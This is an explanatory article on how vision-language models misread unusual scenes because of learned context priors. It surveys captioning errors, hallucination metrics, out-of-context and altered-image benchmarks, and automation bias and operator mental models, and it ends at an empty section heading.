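# How vision-language models misread scenes through wrong assumed context, and what their operators know of the limits

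## Assumed context, operating limits and the operator's picture of the system

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and guide robots. Captioning, or writing a description of an image, is one of the oldest tasks in the field. Captions have improved greatly since 2017, but one kind of error persists. When part of a scene is unclear, the model fills it in with whatever usually appears in similar scenes. If the scene is unusual, the resulting description is wrong but reads as smoothly as a correct one.

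Contextual misinterpretation means reading a scene wrongly because expectations about it outweigh what the image shows. Object detectors, which pick out particular things in a camera feed, and the perception software in cars can make this error as VLMs do, even if they contain no language model. How much harm follows depends a good deal on the operator, the person who relies on the output, supervises it or acts on it, such as a driver, a security officer, a remote helper or a blind user. Operators have reason to look again only if they know that the system has left the conditions it was built for, and even then they need time and something to look at.

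### How a model turns an image into text

Early neural captioners had two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. In Show and Tell, an influential early system analysed in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an encoder already trained to classify photographs reduced the whole picture to one list of numbers. A language model then wrote the caption one word at a time. The developers trained the system on captioned photographs, adjusting the network to make each next word of the caption more probable, given the picture and the correct words so far. The language model received the picture only at the start. After "a man riding a", "horse" and "bicycle" are already strong candidates, whatever the photograph shows.

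CLIP, a model from 2021, learned about images from the web. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and its developers trained the pair on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025). Training pulled matching images and texts together and pushed mismatched ones apart. CLIP can match a picture to a sentence but cannot write the sentence. A modern VLM can, because it connects an image encoder to a large language model. The usual design, as laid out in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), works like this:

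1. The software cuts the image into small patches.
2. The image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that reflects both the patch and its surroundings.
3. A small network, the projector, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence.
5. It produces a word or part of a word, adds that to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

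*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) says that in step 4 the language model handles the patches exactly as if they were words. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes two stages that training often has. The developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connecting part, on image-caption pairs. Then they train the connecting part and the language model together on questions and answers about images. By then the language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about desks, kitchens and roads, and it learned much of what to expect in a kitchen before it received a picture of one.

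### The context prior

A context prior is what a system expects in a scene before it weighs the evidence in the image. It comes from what usually occurs together. Any vision system needs something of the kind, because an image on its own rarely settles what is out there. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, give the example of a circle. Several different objects could cast that outline, but people see a ball, since balls are common and look round from every side. Bayes' rule states how the expectation and the evidence should combine:

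P(W | I) = P(I | W) × P(W) / P(I)

Here W is a possible state of the world and I is the image. P(W) is the prior, P(I | W) is how probable the image would be if W were true, and P(W | I) is how probable W is given the image. With only two candidates for W, P(I) cancels out, and the odds after seeing the image equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by how many times more probable the image is under one candidate than under the other.

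Suppose a blurred photograph shows a small grey shape that is either a computer mouse or a live one. All the numbers here are invented. On desks, computer mice outnumber live mice 99 to 1, and in fields the ratio is reversed. The shape fits a live mouse twice as well as a computer mouse. A second, sharp photograph shows ears and whiskers, which fit a live mouse a thousand times better.

| Place | Photograph | Odds before looking (computer : live) | Evidence (computer : live) | Odds after looking | Chance of a computer mouse |
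| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desk | blurred | 99 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 99 : 2 | 98% |
| Field | blurred | 1 : 99 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 198 | 0.5% |
| Desk | sharp | 99 : 1 | 1 : 1,000 | 99 : 1,000 | 9% |

A blurred shape that is almost certainly a computer mouse when it sits on a desk is almost certainly an animal when it sits in a field. Relying on the setting usually helps. With these numbers, anyone who answers "computer mouse" for every desk is right 99 times in 100 without looking at the photograph. Even a perfect reasoner will mistake a blurred live mouse on a desk for a computer mouse, because the same inference gives the right answer for all the other desks.

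The error is less excusable when the prior belongs to a different place, as when a system trained on offices is used in a pet shop. Swapping in a new prior can be an easy fix if the system stores its prior separately. Yuille and Kersten point to an explicitly Bayesian edge detector whose developers moved it from house interiors to the countryside with good results. But neural networks mostly learn P(W | I) directly from examples, so expectation and evidence are mixed in the same weights and there is no separate prior to replace.

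Do VLMs combine the two in anything like this way? Roughly, yes. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four VLMs 2,765 questions, each with a text passage that supported one answer and an image that supported another. They then scrambled the text and blurred the images by degrees. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition, so they predicted each model's preference with a sum:

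preference = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

The terms e_T and e_V are the evidence from the text and from the image, π₀ is the model's leaning without either, and the β weights allow for a bias towards one source. On combinations of blur and scrambling not used in the fitting, the sum accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. The title includes the word "biased" because setting both weights to 1, as an ideal Bayesian would, gave worse results on all four models, at 48 to 72%.

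That experiment set a passage against a picture. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested pictures that contradict the model's own expectation, which matters more here. For example, one image shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model expects a parrot. They measured the strength of each expectation, or prior, by asking the question without the image. Across eleven open models, answers matched the image in 64 to 82% of such conflicts. They matched it less often when the prior was stronger and when the picture was degraded, and the two effects added up much as Bayes' rule would suggest. In the seven models that allowed the cleanest test, the heaviest blur cut the share of answers matching the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong.

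However, clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between individual cases, so nobody can use them to predict which particular eagle a model will mistake for a parrot.

A caption that puts a parrot on the pirate's shoulder is also a hallucination, which here means a statement in a model's output about something the image does not contain. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as a claim that is false in whatever reference world the task assumes. Its survey of work on VLMs separates hallucinations in which strong priors override the picture from those in which perception fails. Only the first kind is contextual misinterpretation. Contextual misinterpretation can also occur without hallucination, since a car can misread a scene without stating anything.

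### Operating limits and the operator's mental model

Engineers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as place, weather, light and traffic. A driving system's ODD might be dry motorways in daylight. Regulators ask vehicle makers to document the ODD, and some vehicles check parts of it themselves. For instance, a vehicle may switch off automatic lane changes when it detects heavy traffic. The idea applies easily to other vision systems. A captioner's ODD could cover the kind of camera, lighting and place.

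The operator works from a mental model, their own less exact picture of what the system can do and when it fails. This picture may come from a manual, advertising, or months of watching the system get things right.

Human-factors researchers worked out decades ago why an operator's picture of a system goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at people who supervise automatic control in industrial plants. An operator running a process by hand gradually builds up a set of predictions and decisions about it. Some operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. Someone who has only been watching the automatic system lacks this preparation and has to take over with minimal information. Bainbridge also cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a source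 for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Researchers call the result a loss of situation awareness, meaning the person no longer has a good grasp of what is going on. Slides from SA Technologies, a human-factors consultancy, divide the problem into trouble noticing that a system has failed and trouble working out what state it is in. They also list poor mental models as a reason people misunderstand automation.

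Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence or without checking it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts or that they never checked. In one of the experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right.

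The students knew the aid made mistakes and still didn't check. They underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. But they did better overall than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, so taking the aid away would have been a poor remedy.

### When scene, system and operator disagree

The actual scene, the scene the system assumes, and the conditions the operator believes the system can handle may not match. Suppose a pest-control firm looking for mice runs night photographs of an office through a captioning model, and an inspector reads the captions.

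| Scene the system assumes | Inspector's belief about night photographs | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The system can handle them | The captions save time |
| Correct | The system can't handle them | The inspector checks photographs needlessly |
| Wrong: a live mouse becomes a computer mouse | The system can't handle them | The inspector opens the photograph and probably sees the mouse |
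| Wrong: a live mouse becomes a computer mouse | The system can handle them | The office gets a clean bill of health |

Too little trust is mostly harmless, though it wastes effort and may lead someone to ignore a correct warning. A wrong assumption is also fairly harmless if the operator expects it and can do something about it. The inspector can open the photograph, but a blind user can't inspect it, and a driver may have only a second or two. It is dangerous when the system misreads a scene and the operator believes the scene is familiar to it, because then nobody is looking for the error. Even then, the error does damage only if somebody acts on the output, so a wrong caption in a holiday album is harmless.

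Lucky results can mislead an operator about a system's limits. If the captioner happens to get a month of night photographs right, in conditions its makers never designed it for, nothing bad has happened yet, but the inspector now believes that it works at night.

Knowing the ODD isn't enough either, because an unusual object can appear well within it, such as on a dry motorway at noon. The operator and the system may also see different versions of the image. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested take in images at a fixed size of 336 or 224 pixels. An inspector viewing the full-size photograph may see whiskers that aren't visible in the model's smaller version, and may reasonably find it hard to believe that the model could miss them. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a fluent caption of the wrong animal is far from an obvious failure.

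### The claim that machines cannot read context

*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 column in Communications of the ACM, goes further, arguing that machines cannot read the context in which people use them and so cannot detect improper use and warn the user. Drawing on philosophy, it argues that people share background knowledge too obvious to state, which therefore cannot be written into a machine. A neural network learns its own rules, but these are fixed after training, and retraining is too slow to help when the situation changes. The column concludes that designers should leave judgements about context to people and test every system under the conditions in which it will operate. Later sections test the column's argument against captioners, a gun detector and cars.

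The column's account of its main example, the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, is inaccurate. It says that an algorithm tagged a car approaching the airport as a likely suicide bomber, and that an operator with doubts had too little time to resolve them. But General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said that a strike team had followed the car for about eight hours while comparing what it saw with intelligence about a planned attack (U.S. Central Command, 2021). He stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", though he also said that the threat had left no time to study the target's longer-term habits. The car was stationary in a compound about three kilometres from the airport when the missile hit, killing as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children.

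McKenzie's account of the findings mentions no targeting algorithm. The Air Force inspector general blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The full report is classified, so software may have played a part that isn't public. But Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian harm, has published excerpts from Central Command's inquiry that show people misreading the scene, which suggests that people have context priors too. One official counted the "careful" way the driver loaded the car as a reason to strike. The driver was an aid worker who routinely collected water.

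The column's claim concerns the context of use: who is asking, where, and what depends on the answer. VLMs do respond to context inside the picture, and the trouble is often that they respond to it too much. Even for the context of use, "cannot" looks too strong, because a car that switches off a function in heavy traffic has detected one narrow way of leaving its limits. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a deployed VLM could measure its prior in advance, by answering the question without the image, and flag the cases where the prior is most likely to override the picture. They also found that adding words before a statement could strengthen or weaken the prior, and that the answers of the three models they tried this on shifted accordingly. So an operator can give a VLM some of the missing context without retraining it. The pest-control inspector could type in that the photographs come from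 an office with mice, but only after realising that the captioner lacks this information.

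## Captions that turned accidents into ordinary scenes, 2015 to 2025

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) ran three photographs through a captioning network and printed the captions. One photograph, from the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, shows a TransAsia airliner tipped on its side above a road in Taipei in February 2015, moments before it crashed. The network captioned it "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport".

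Lake and colleagues argued that a network like this often gets the main objects right but misses the physical forces, people's mental states and the causal links between things. On their account, people understand a scene by building a story that explains it, using intuitive physics, some of which infants already have, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Very basic intuitive physics is enough to tell that the plane in the Taipei photograph can't be parked, because nothing is holding it up.

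This explains why the network failed to reject its caption. The tarmac in the caption probably came from the context prior, since most photographs of airliners show them at airports. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a captioner that was especially prone to this kind of error. A detector listed words for things in the image, a language model with no access to the image turned the words into 500 likely captions, and a third component picked the caption that best matched the image. If "airplane" was on the list, the language model would mostly propose ordinary sentences about airplanes, and the third component had to choose from those proposals.

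Three captions picked as illustrations can't show how common the error was. For more examples, Lake and colleagues pointed readers to a Twitter bot that captioned news photographs. Its maker, announcing it in *INTERESTING.JPG* (2015), was curious what a captioner would produce for images unlike those in its training set, so the bot's captions weren't a representative sample either. Captioners of this generation also sometimes misnamed objects. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) reports that one captioner, trained on roughly 1,600 scenes with suitcases, applied "suitcase" and "luggage" to things that only looked a bit like them.

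### Counting objects that aren't there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a way to count hallucinated objects in captions, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. CHAIR relies on MS-COCO, a large public collection of photographs of common objects in everyday settings. Each photograph has five human-written captions, and annotators have outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds.

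A program searches each machine-written caption for words that name one of the 80 kinds. It has a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person, and a special check so that a hot dog doesn't count as a dog. An object is hallucinated if it is neither among the labelled objects nor in any of the five human captions. Two fractions follow:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

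CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Two captioners described the same photograph of a woman on the phone, in which there was no bench:

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" | person, phone, bench | bench |
| "A woman is talking on a cell phone" | person, phone | none |

For this pair, CHAIR_i is 1/5 (20%) and CHAIR_s is 1/2 (50%). On the standard test images, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the captioner.

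Developers' usual scores were poor at catching such errors. CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written ones, gave the caption with the imaginary bench 0.87 and the correct caption 0.54. A caption can match enough of the expected words to make up for one false object. Some developers had also started training captioners to get high CIDEr scores. After this extra training, the TopDown captioner's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

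Rohrbach and colleagues also looked for the cause by training one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict each word from the preceding words alone. A captioning model had described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the words-only model's top prediction was "fork". The researchers then built several versions of TopDown with parts removed. The versions that hallucinated more made errors more like those of the words-only model.

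The false objects were mostly things that fit the scene. Almost every captioner hallucinated dining tables more than any other object, often just after the word "sitting". Captioners also tended to add laptops to scenes with cats. A harder test used pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. Three of the four captioners tested hallucinated more, with the worst rising from 15.4% of captions to 21.3%. The fourth improved, but its object detector had trained on images from the harder test.

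CHAIR would give the caption about the parked aeroplane a perfect score, because the aeroplane is the only one of the 80 kinds of object that the caption mentions, and it is in the photograph. "Tarmac" and "airport" aren't on the list, and the method doesn't check whether "parked" is true. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers have since widened their definition of hallucination to cover false attributes, false relations between objects, or any inaccuracy. But CHAIR is still used, for instance to score open-ended captions in *From Suppression to Repair* (2026).

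Today's CHAIR scores are not comparable with those of 2018, because captions have become much longer. The early ones averaged about nine words. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe the image in detail and allows up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of not being in the image, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one such error. A caption with 15 objects has a 54% chance, although the model is equally reliable in both cases.

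Office software also added automatic captioning, which made similar mistakes. *ROME* (2023) tested PowerPoint's image descriptions on 100 images that other captioners had already got wrong. PowerPoint got 46 wrong, though the choice of images probably inflated that figure. It left something out in 29 cases, misnamed an object in 13 and miscounted in three. In the remaining case it got the action wrong, describing a woman lying on the shore as paddling.

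### Nine models on the same pictures

MS-COCO photographs show common things in their usual places, so they are an easy test for a system that relies on what usually goes together. In *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI*, Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein (2021) tested OSCAR, then one of the best captioning models, on these photographs and on 500 film stills of complicated social situations. They scored how close descriptions were in meaning, with 0 as the average for unrelated sentences. On MS-COCO, OSCAR's captions were closer to people's descriptions (0.42) than people's descriptions were to each other (0.35). On the film stills, OSCAR's score fell to 0.21, while the score between people was 0.36.

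Five years later, two of the three, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), repeated the comparison in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*. They tested four older captioners, the earliest from 2017, and five VLMs built on large language models (GPT-4, o1, GPT-5.1, Gemini and Gemini 3) on 100 random MS-COCO images and 100 film stills. Research assistants had chosen stills for which they could ask a question that required reasoning about social interactions or complex behaviour.

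For each image, 20 people each wrote a description, and another 50 voted on which fitted best. The winner became the gold standard. The researchers then turned every description into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely each list matched the gold standard's. They scored the four next-best and the four worst human descriptions in the same way to get a range of human scores.

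The older captioners did about as well as the worst human descriptions on MS-COCO, but significantly worse than them on the film stills. The five VLMs came close to the best human descriptions on both sets. For a still of a boy getting an injection, the 2017 captioner produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a 2024 VLM described a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient who was reacting energetically. For a still of people fleeing a burning town, the 2017 captioner produced "A group of people sitting in front of a building", while Gemini, from 2023, described a woman looking on as people fled a burning building.

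The study also sorted the models' mistakes into five types. The last column gives the average similarity to the gold standard for descriptions with each type of error. Descriptions with none averaged 0.71.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The model misses a relevant object | The 2017 captioner missed a torch | 0.405 |
| Recognition | The model misnames an object | Gemini took a wall lamp for a second gun | 0.411 |
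| Hallucination | The model adds an object | The 2017 captioner added a frisbee | 0.381 |
| Scene understanding | The model recognises something relevant but leaves it out | Gemini left out the hospital ward | 0.467 |
| Spatial dependence | The description depends on different parts of the image than people's descriptions do | The 2017 captioner relied on different regions than people did | 0.560 |

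To test spatial dependence, the researchers covered about a third of each image with a black mask, in three positions, and collected new descriptions from people and models. If covering a region changes a description a lot, the description depended on that region. They recorded an error when a model's pattern of changes across the three positions matched people's patterns much less closely than those matched each other. In the 2021 study, which used a similar test on 46 stills, two groups of people agreed closely on which images the masks affected most (a correlation of 0.87), but OSCAR's results were almost uncorrelated with theirs (0.045).

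The older captioners made all five types of error, and made more of the first four on film stills than on MS-COCO. The VLMs made almost none of the first four types on either set. Only spatial dependence errors remained common, though they too had declined over the years on the film stills. These errors were also associated with the smallest loss of similarity. Reaching the right description from a different part of the picture isn't obviously a fault, but it may mean that a model will fail where people don't.

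### How far the improvement goes

The gap between the older captioners and the VLMs is too large to be an artifact of the method. VLMs describe ordinary photographs, and even fairly complicated film scenes, far better than captioners did in 2017. It is much less clear whether VLMs have stopped describing accidents as ordinary scenes, and one of the paper's examples suggests that they hadn't by 2024.

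In the human description of a surfing photograph, a large wave throws the man off his board and he falls backward. The 2017 captioner produced "A man riding a wave on a surfboard in the ocean". The 2024 model, o1, described him as "maneuvering his board on a breaking wave". Both models described a fall as a ride, the same mistake as describing the crashing plane as parked, although Murlidaran and Eckstein present the photograph as a simple scene that the models describe much as people do.

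Both models correctly named the man, the board and the wave, and neither added an object, but they got the event wrong. None of the study's five error types covers a wrong event, and CHAIR would not register an error either.

The mistake might lower the similarity score only slightly, since a man riding a wave and a man falling off one make nearly the same scene except for the fall. The researchers checked the score against human raters, and it agreed with individual raters better than the raters agreed with each other. But they checked only descriptions from three of the older captioners, which often made gross mistakes, so the result is a weaker guide to how well the score works on fluent descriptions in which one wrong word changes the meaning.

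The sample is small because someone had to probe the models by hand for every image. If a model hallucinates nothing in 200 images, its true rate on similar images could still be about 1.5%. That rate would be excellent for captioning a photo album, but less good for someone who gets dozens of captions a day and can't check them. The researchers resampled their images to estimate the uncertainty, but resampling can't account for kinds of scenes missing from the set.

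The VLMs could have seen these scenes from commercial films in training, so the researchers repeated the test on 100 images of their own that weren't online when the models came out. The VLMs again came close to human performance, which suggests that prior exposure doesn't explain the result. But directors, unlike dashcams, compose shots so that an audience can follow them, and the event in a film scene is often the one that the setting leads viewers to expect. A model with a strong context prior could therefore do well on film stills without being as good at reading dashcam frames of real crashes.

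The prompt asked the VLMs to "make your best guess" at what might be happening, in one sentence, and to avoid objects that didn't help to explain the scene. That is reasonable for a comparison with people who were also interpreting a picture, but it favors a confident, plausible story over an admission of uncertainty. The one-sentence limit also leaves less room for false objects than a request for detail would. Three of the four older captioners couldn't take a prompt, and the fourth got only "Describe Image", so some of the measured improvement may come from better instructions.

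The method of counting hallucinations also differed slightly between old and new models. Objects the model misnamed were included in the count for the older captioners but treated only as recognition errors for the VLMs. This exaggerates the fall in hallucinations, but recognition errors fell too, so the overall trend holds.

Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against reading their results as evidence of human-level perception in general, and cite work in which VLMs did poorly on orientation, counting and spatial relations. The understanding of causes that Lake and colleagues found missing in 2016 also still seems incomplete. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), which takes their paper as its starting point, cites studies from 2023 and 2025 that found VLMs still had a limited grasp of the physical world. A VLM could describe most surfing photographs correctly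 without any such grasp, because most of them show people riding waves. To test whether its descriptions depend on what each picture shows, researchers need deliberately unusual pictures, such as the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder.

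## Tests with out-of-place objects and altered familiar images

Researchers make unusual pictures in two main ways. Some put an object in a scene where it doesn't belong, such as a large ham on an office desk. Others change one detail of a familiar image, such as the number of stripes on an Adidas shoe. If the model relies on expectation, it will give a wrong answer that the researchers can predict, so they can tell this error from an ordinary mistake.

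### Objects in the wrong scene

For *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) started with ordinary photographs without people or animals, each with one marked object, such as a laptop in an office. They used image-editing software to erase the object and paint in another of similar real-world size. They chose replacements whose names had high, medium or low relatedness to the scene's name, according to a database of word meanings. In 1,848 images they swapped the object for another of the same kind, such as one laptop for another, to check whether the editing itself caused errors. The dataset has 18,395 images, including the originals and versions with the object missing.

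Six fairly small VLMs, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, had to name the object at given coordinates in each image. They correctly named roughly 80% of original objects and same-kind replacements. For other replacements, accuracy was about 50% when the new object was closely related to the scene and about 40% when it wasn't.

An unsuitable scene can't explain most of that fall, because the models already lost 30 points with objects that suited the scene. The replacements may have been harder to name than laptops. Only the last ten points or so look like an effect of context.

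Better evidence comes from a second part of the experiment, in which the researchers covered either the object or its surroundings with random visual noise. With moderate noise over the object, the models still named about half of the originals and same-kind replacements, but almost none of the rest. Context helped when object and scene agreed, since the models could guess a laptop from the office around it. Moderate noise over the surroundings improved accuracy in most conditions, perhaps because it made the object stand out. Accuracy kept rising with heavier noise only for the objects least related to the scene, because for these the scene was a distraction.

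Merlo and colleagues also examined attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input as it produces each word, in one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. The model gave more attention to an object when it named it correctly, mostly in its middle layers. Out-of-place objects got more attention than fitting ones even when the model misnamed them, so it may detect that something is odd and still get the name wrong. But attention was lowest for objects that fitted the scene moderately well, and higher for those that fitted best. The same patterns appeared in a separate set of 1,136 unedited photographs of real rooms, so traces of image editing can't fully explain them. However, the researchers examined attention in only one very small model, and attention weights don't prove what caused an answer.

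A test can also leave the image unaltered and change the question. For an image of a baseball field containing both a bat and a vehicle, *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) asked about the vehicle instead of the bat. For a rural scene with a cow, it asked about a sheep that wasn't there. Four VLMs, including GPT-5, had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original 50 questions, but around 60 on the new ones. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and guessing would score about 50. In other examples, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

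Visual difficulty could explain some of the fall. Li and colleagues rule it out because the images were identical, but a vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller or harder to make out than a bat. Their larger benchmark, with 2,000 questions, has the same weakness, because its unexpected objects that are present come from the smaller half of the objects in each image. GPT-5 scored 79 on it. Two object detectors, which aren't built around a large language model, scored about 72, so some of the difficulty is probably that small objects are hard to find.

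### Inferring a scene from a single object

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, removed the scene instead. They showed 2,392 objects on a plain grey background to two VLMs, LLaVA 1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, and asked which of eight scenes, such as kitchen, bedroom or coast, each object came from. With the whole picture, the models were right about 97% of the time. With only the object, LLaVA was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many of the mistakes were scenes in which the object sometimes occurs, and if these count as correct, both models reach about 85%.

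The models also had to name each object, choosing from eight options. The table splits their scene accuracy by whether they got the name right.

| Model | Scene correct, object named correctly | Scene correct, object misnamed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 65.6% | 41.8% |
| InternVL | 60.4% | 31.0% |

Even when the models misnamed an object, they picked the right scene for it two to three times as often as chance. The wrong names on offer were all things typical of the other seven scenes, so a model that inferred the scene from a wrong name would usually have picked the wrong scene. The object's appearance probably suggests a scene directly. A white metal box with a glass door may look like part of a kitchen whether or not the model can tell that it is an oven. Vilas and colleagues likewise conclude that the models encode some scene information separately from the object's identity.

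The models' answers about the object and the scene often clashed. Only 62% of LLaVA's scene choices could plausibly contain the object it had named, compared with 84% of InternVL's. So an operator who corrects a model about an object may not have corrected its idea of the scene. In a dark photograph, one half-visible shape could lead a model to assume many other things about the scene, even if it has misidentified the shape.

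### Animals with an extra leg

Expectations can also come from the object itself. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The models first answered questions about 66 unaltered images, such as how many stripes an Adidas logo has, and got every one right. They then answered similar questions about altered images. Some of these showed animals from 91 species, each with a leg added by an image generator, and people removed pictures in which the extra leg wasn't clear.

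| Images | What the researchers changed | Correct | Expected but wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | One feature, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6% | 93% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% |
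| Optical illusions | In half of them, the well-known answer is now wrong | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The models' average accuracy of 17% is inflated by the illusion questions, which have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets half of them right. Without those questions, the average is 11%. The grids are the most like a scene. Vo and colleagues invented them, so no model could have memorised them, and the models' expectations came from the neighbouring cells.

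People did much better on the animals, counting the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. They found some other tasks harder, and with limited time they scored between about 45% and 96%.

The models showed little uncertainty. When the researchers ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times on every question, the most common answer came up 93% of the time on average. When asked, the models put their confidence at 91% on average, but they were right only 18% of the time. An operator who repeated the question, or asked "are you sure?", would have become more convinced of the wrong answer.

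Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. For the animals, though, this also removed most of the animal, because the researchers cropped the pictures to the part with the legs. The crop mainly removed the evidence that the animal was, for example, a puma, and with it the reason to expect four legs.

### Scores of newer models

GPT-5 scored 31% on the full benchmark, with 85% on chess pieces but under 5% on animals. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on two of the seven tasks, game boards and logos, and the model's scores were roughly double those that Vo and colleagues reported for GPT-5. In an informal test by Batra, *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro got all four altered drawings right, including a cat with six legs. This result is more favourable, but the evidence is much weaker. The drawings were crude, and the cat drawing had "Count carefully!"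 written on it.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), one of two larger tests from 2026 that include more recent models, used 554 pairs of images that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. On questions with four answer choices, sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People got 97.5% of the altered ones right. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored below average on altered ones, so high accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how a model will handle altered ones. Missing parts were much harder than extra ones. Models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing, but only 22 to 36% of the time when there were extra parts.

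Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, built a test around things that are rare but real, to address the possible objection that no user will ever photograph a four-eared rabbit. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models they tested answered 114. The test has 4,500 questions, some with photographs from the web and others with generated images.

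Ma and colleagues also point out that models don't all have the same expectations. Like Vankadaru and DuTell, they therefore asked each model every question without the image as well as with it. Their main measure, the prior adherence rate, uses only questions on which the first answer was wrong:

prior adherence rate = questions where the model repeats its first answer / questions where its first answer was wrong

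When the picture contradicted the answer a model would have given without it, GPT-5.5 still gave that answer 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. The rates for the 21 open models ranged from 30% to 72%.

| Test | Model | Correct on unusual images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vo and colleagues, all seven tasks | GPT-5 | 31% |
| Same test, game boards only | GPT-5.2 | 36% |
| Same test, logos only | GPT-5.2 | 33% |
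| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 70% |
| Same test | Gemini 3 Flash | 68% |
| Same test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% |

The tests differ too much for the table to serve as a record of progress. Ma and colleagues' overall results mostly suggest that bigger models are less likely to answer with what is typical instead of what the image shows, although the researchers say that size doesn't help. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the adherence rate falls steadily from 52% in the smallest model to 30% in the largest. The claim that size doesn't help holds better for some categories of question. The researchers also picked questions where the typical answer is wrong, so a 30% error rate here doesn't mean that a model gets 30% of everyday pictures wrong.

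Published tests also lag behind the models. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026), a benchmark of counterintuitive pictures, reports that most models got only about 30% of its questions on object colour right. But the commercial models in its results include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already old. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in their main test. Switching it on in four open models added only 3.8 points on average, but it might do more for a stronger model. The scores are good evidence that the problem persisted into 2026, but they don't reliably show how large it is in the best models now.

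### Whether models miss the detail or fail to use it

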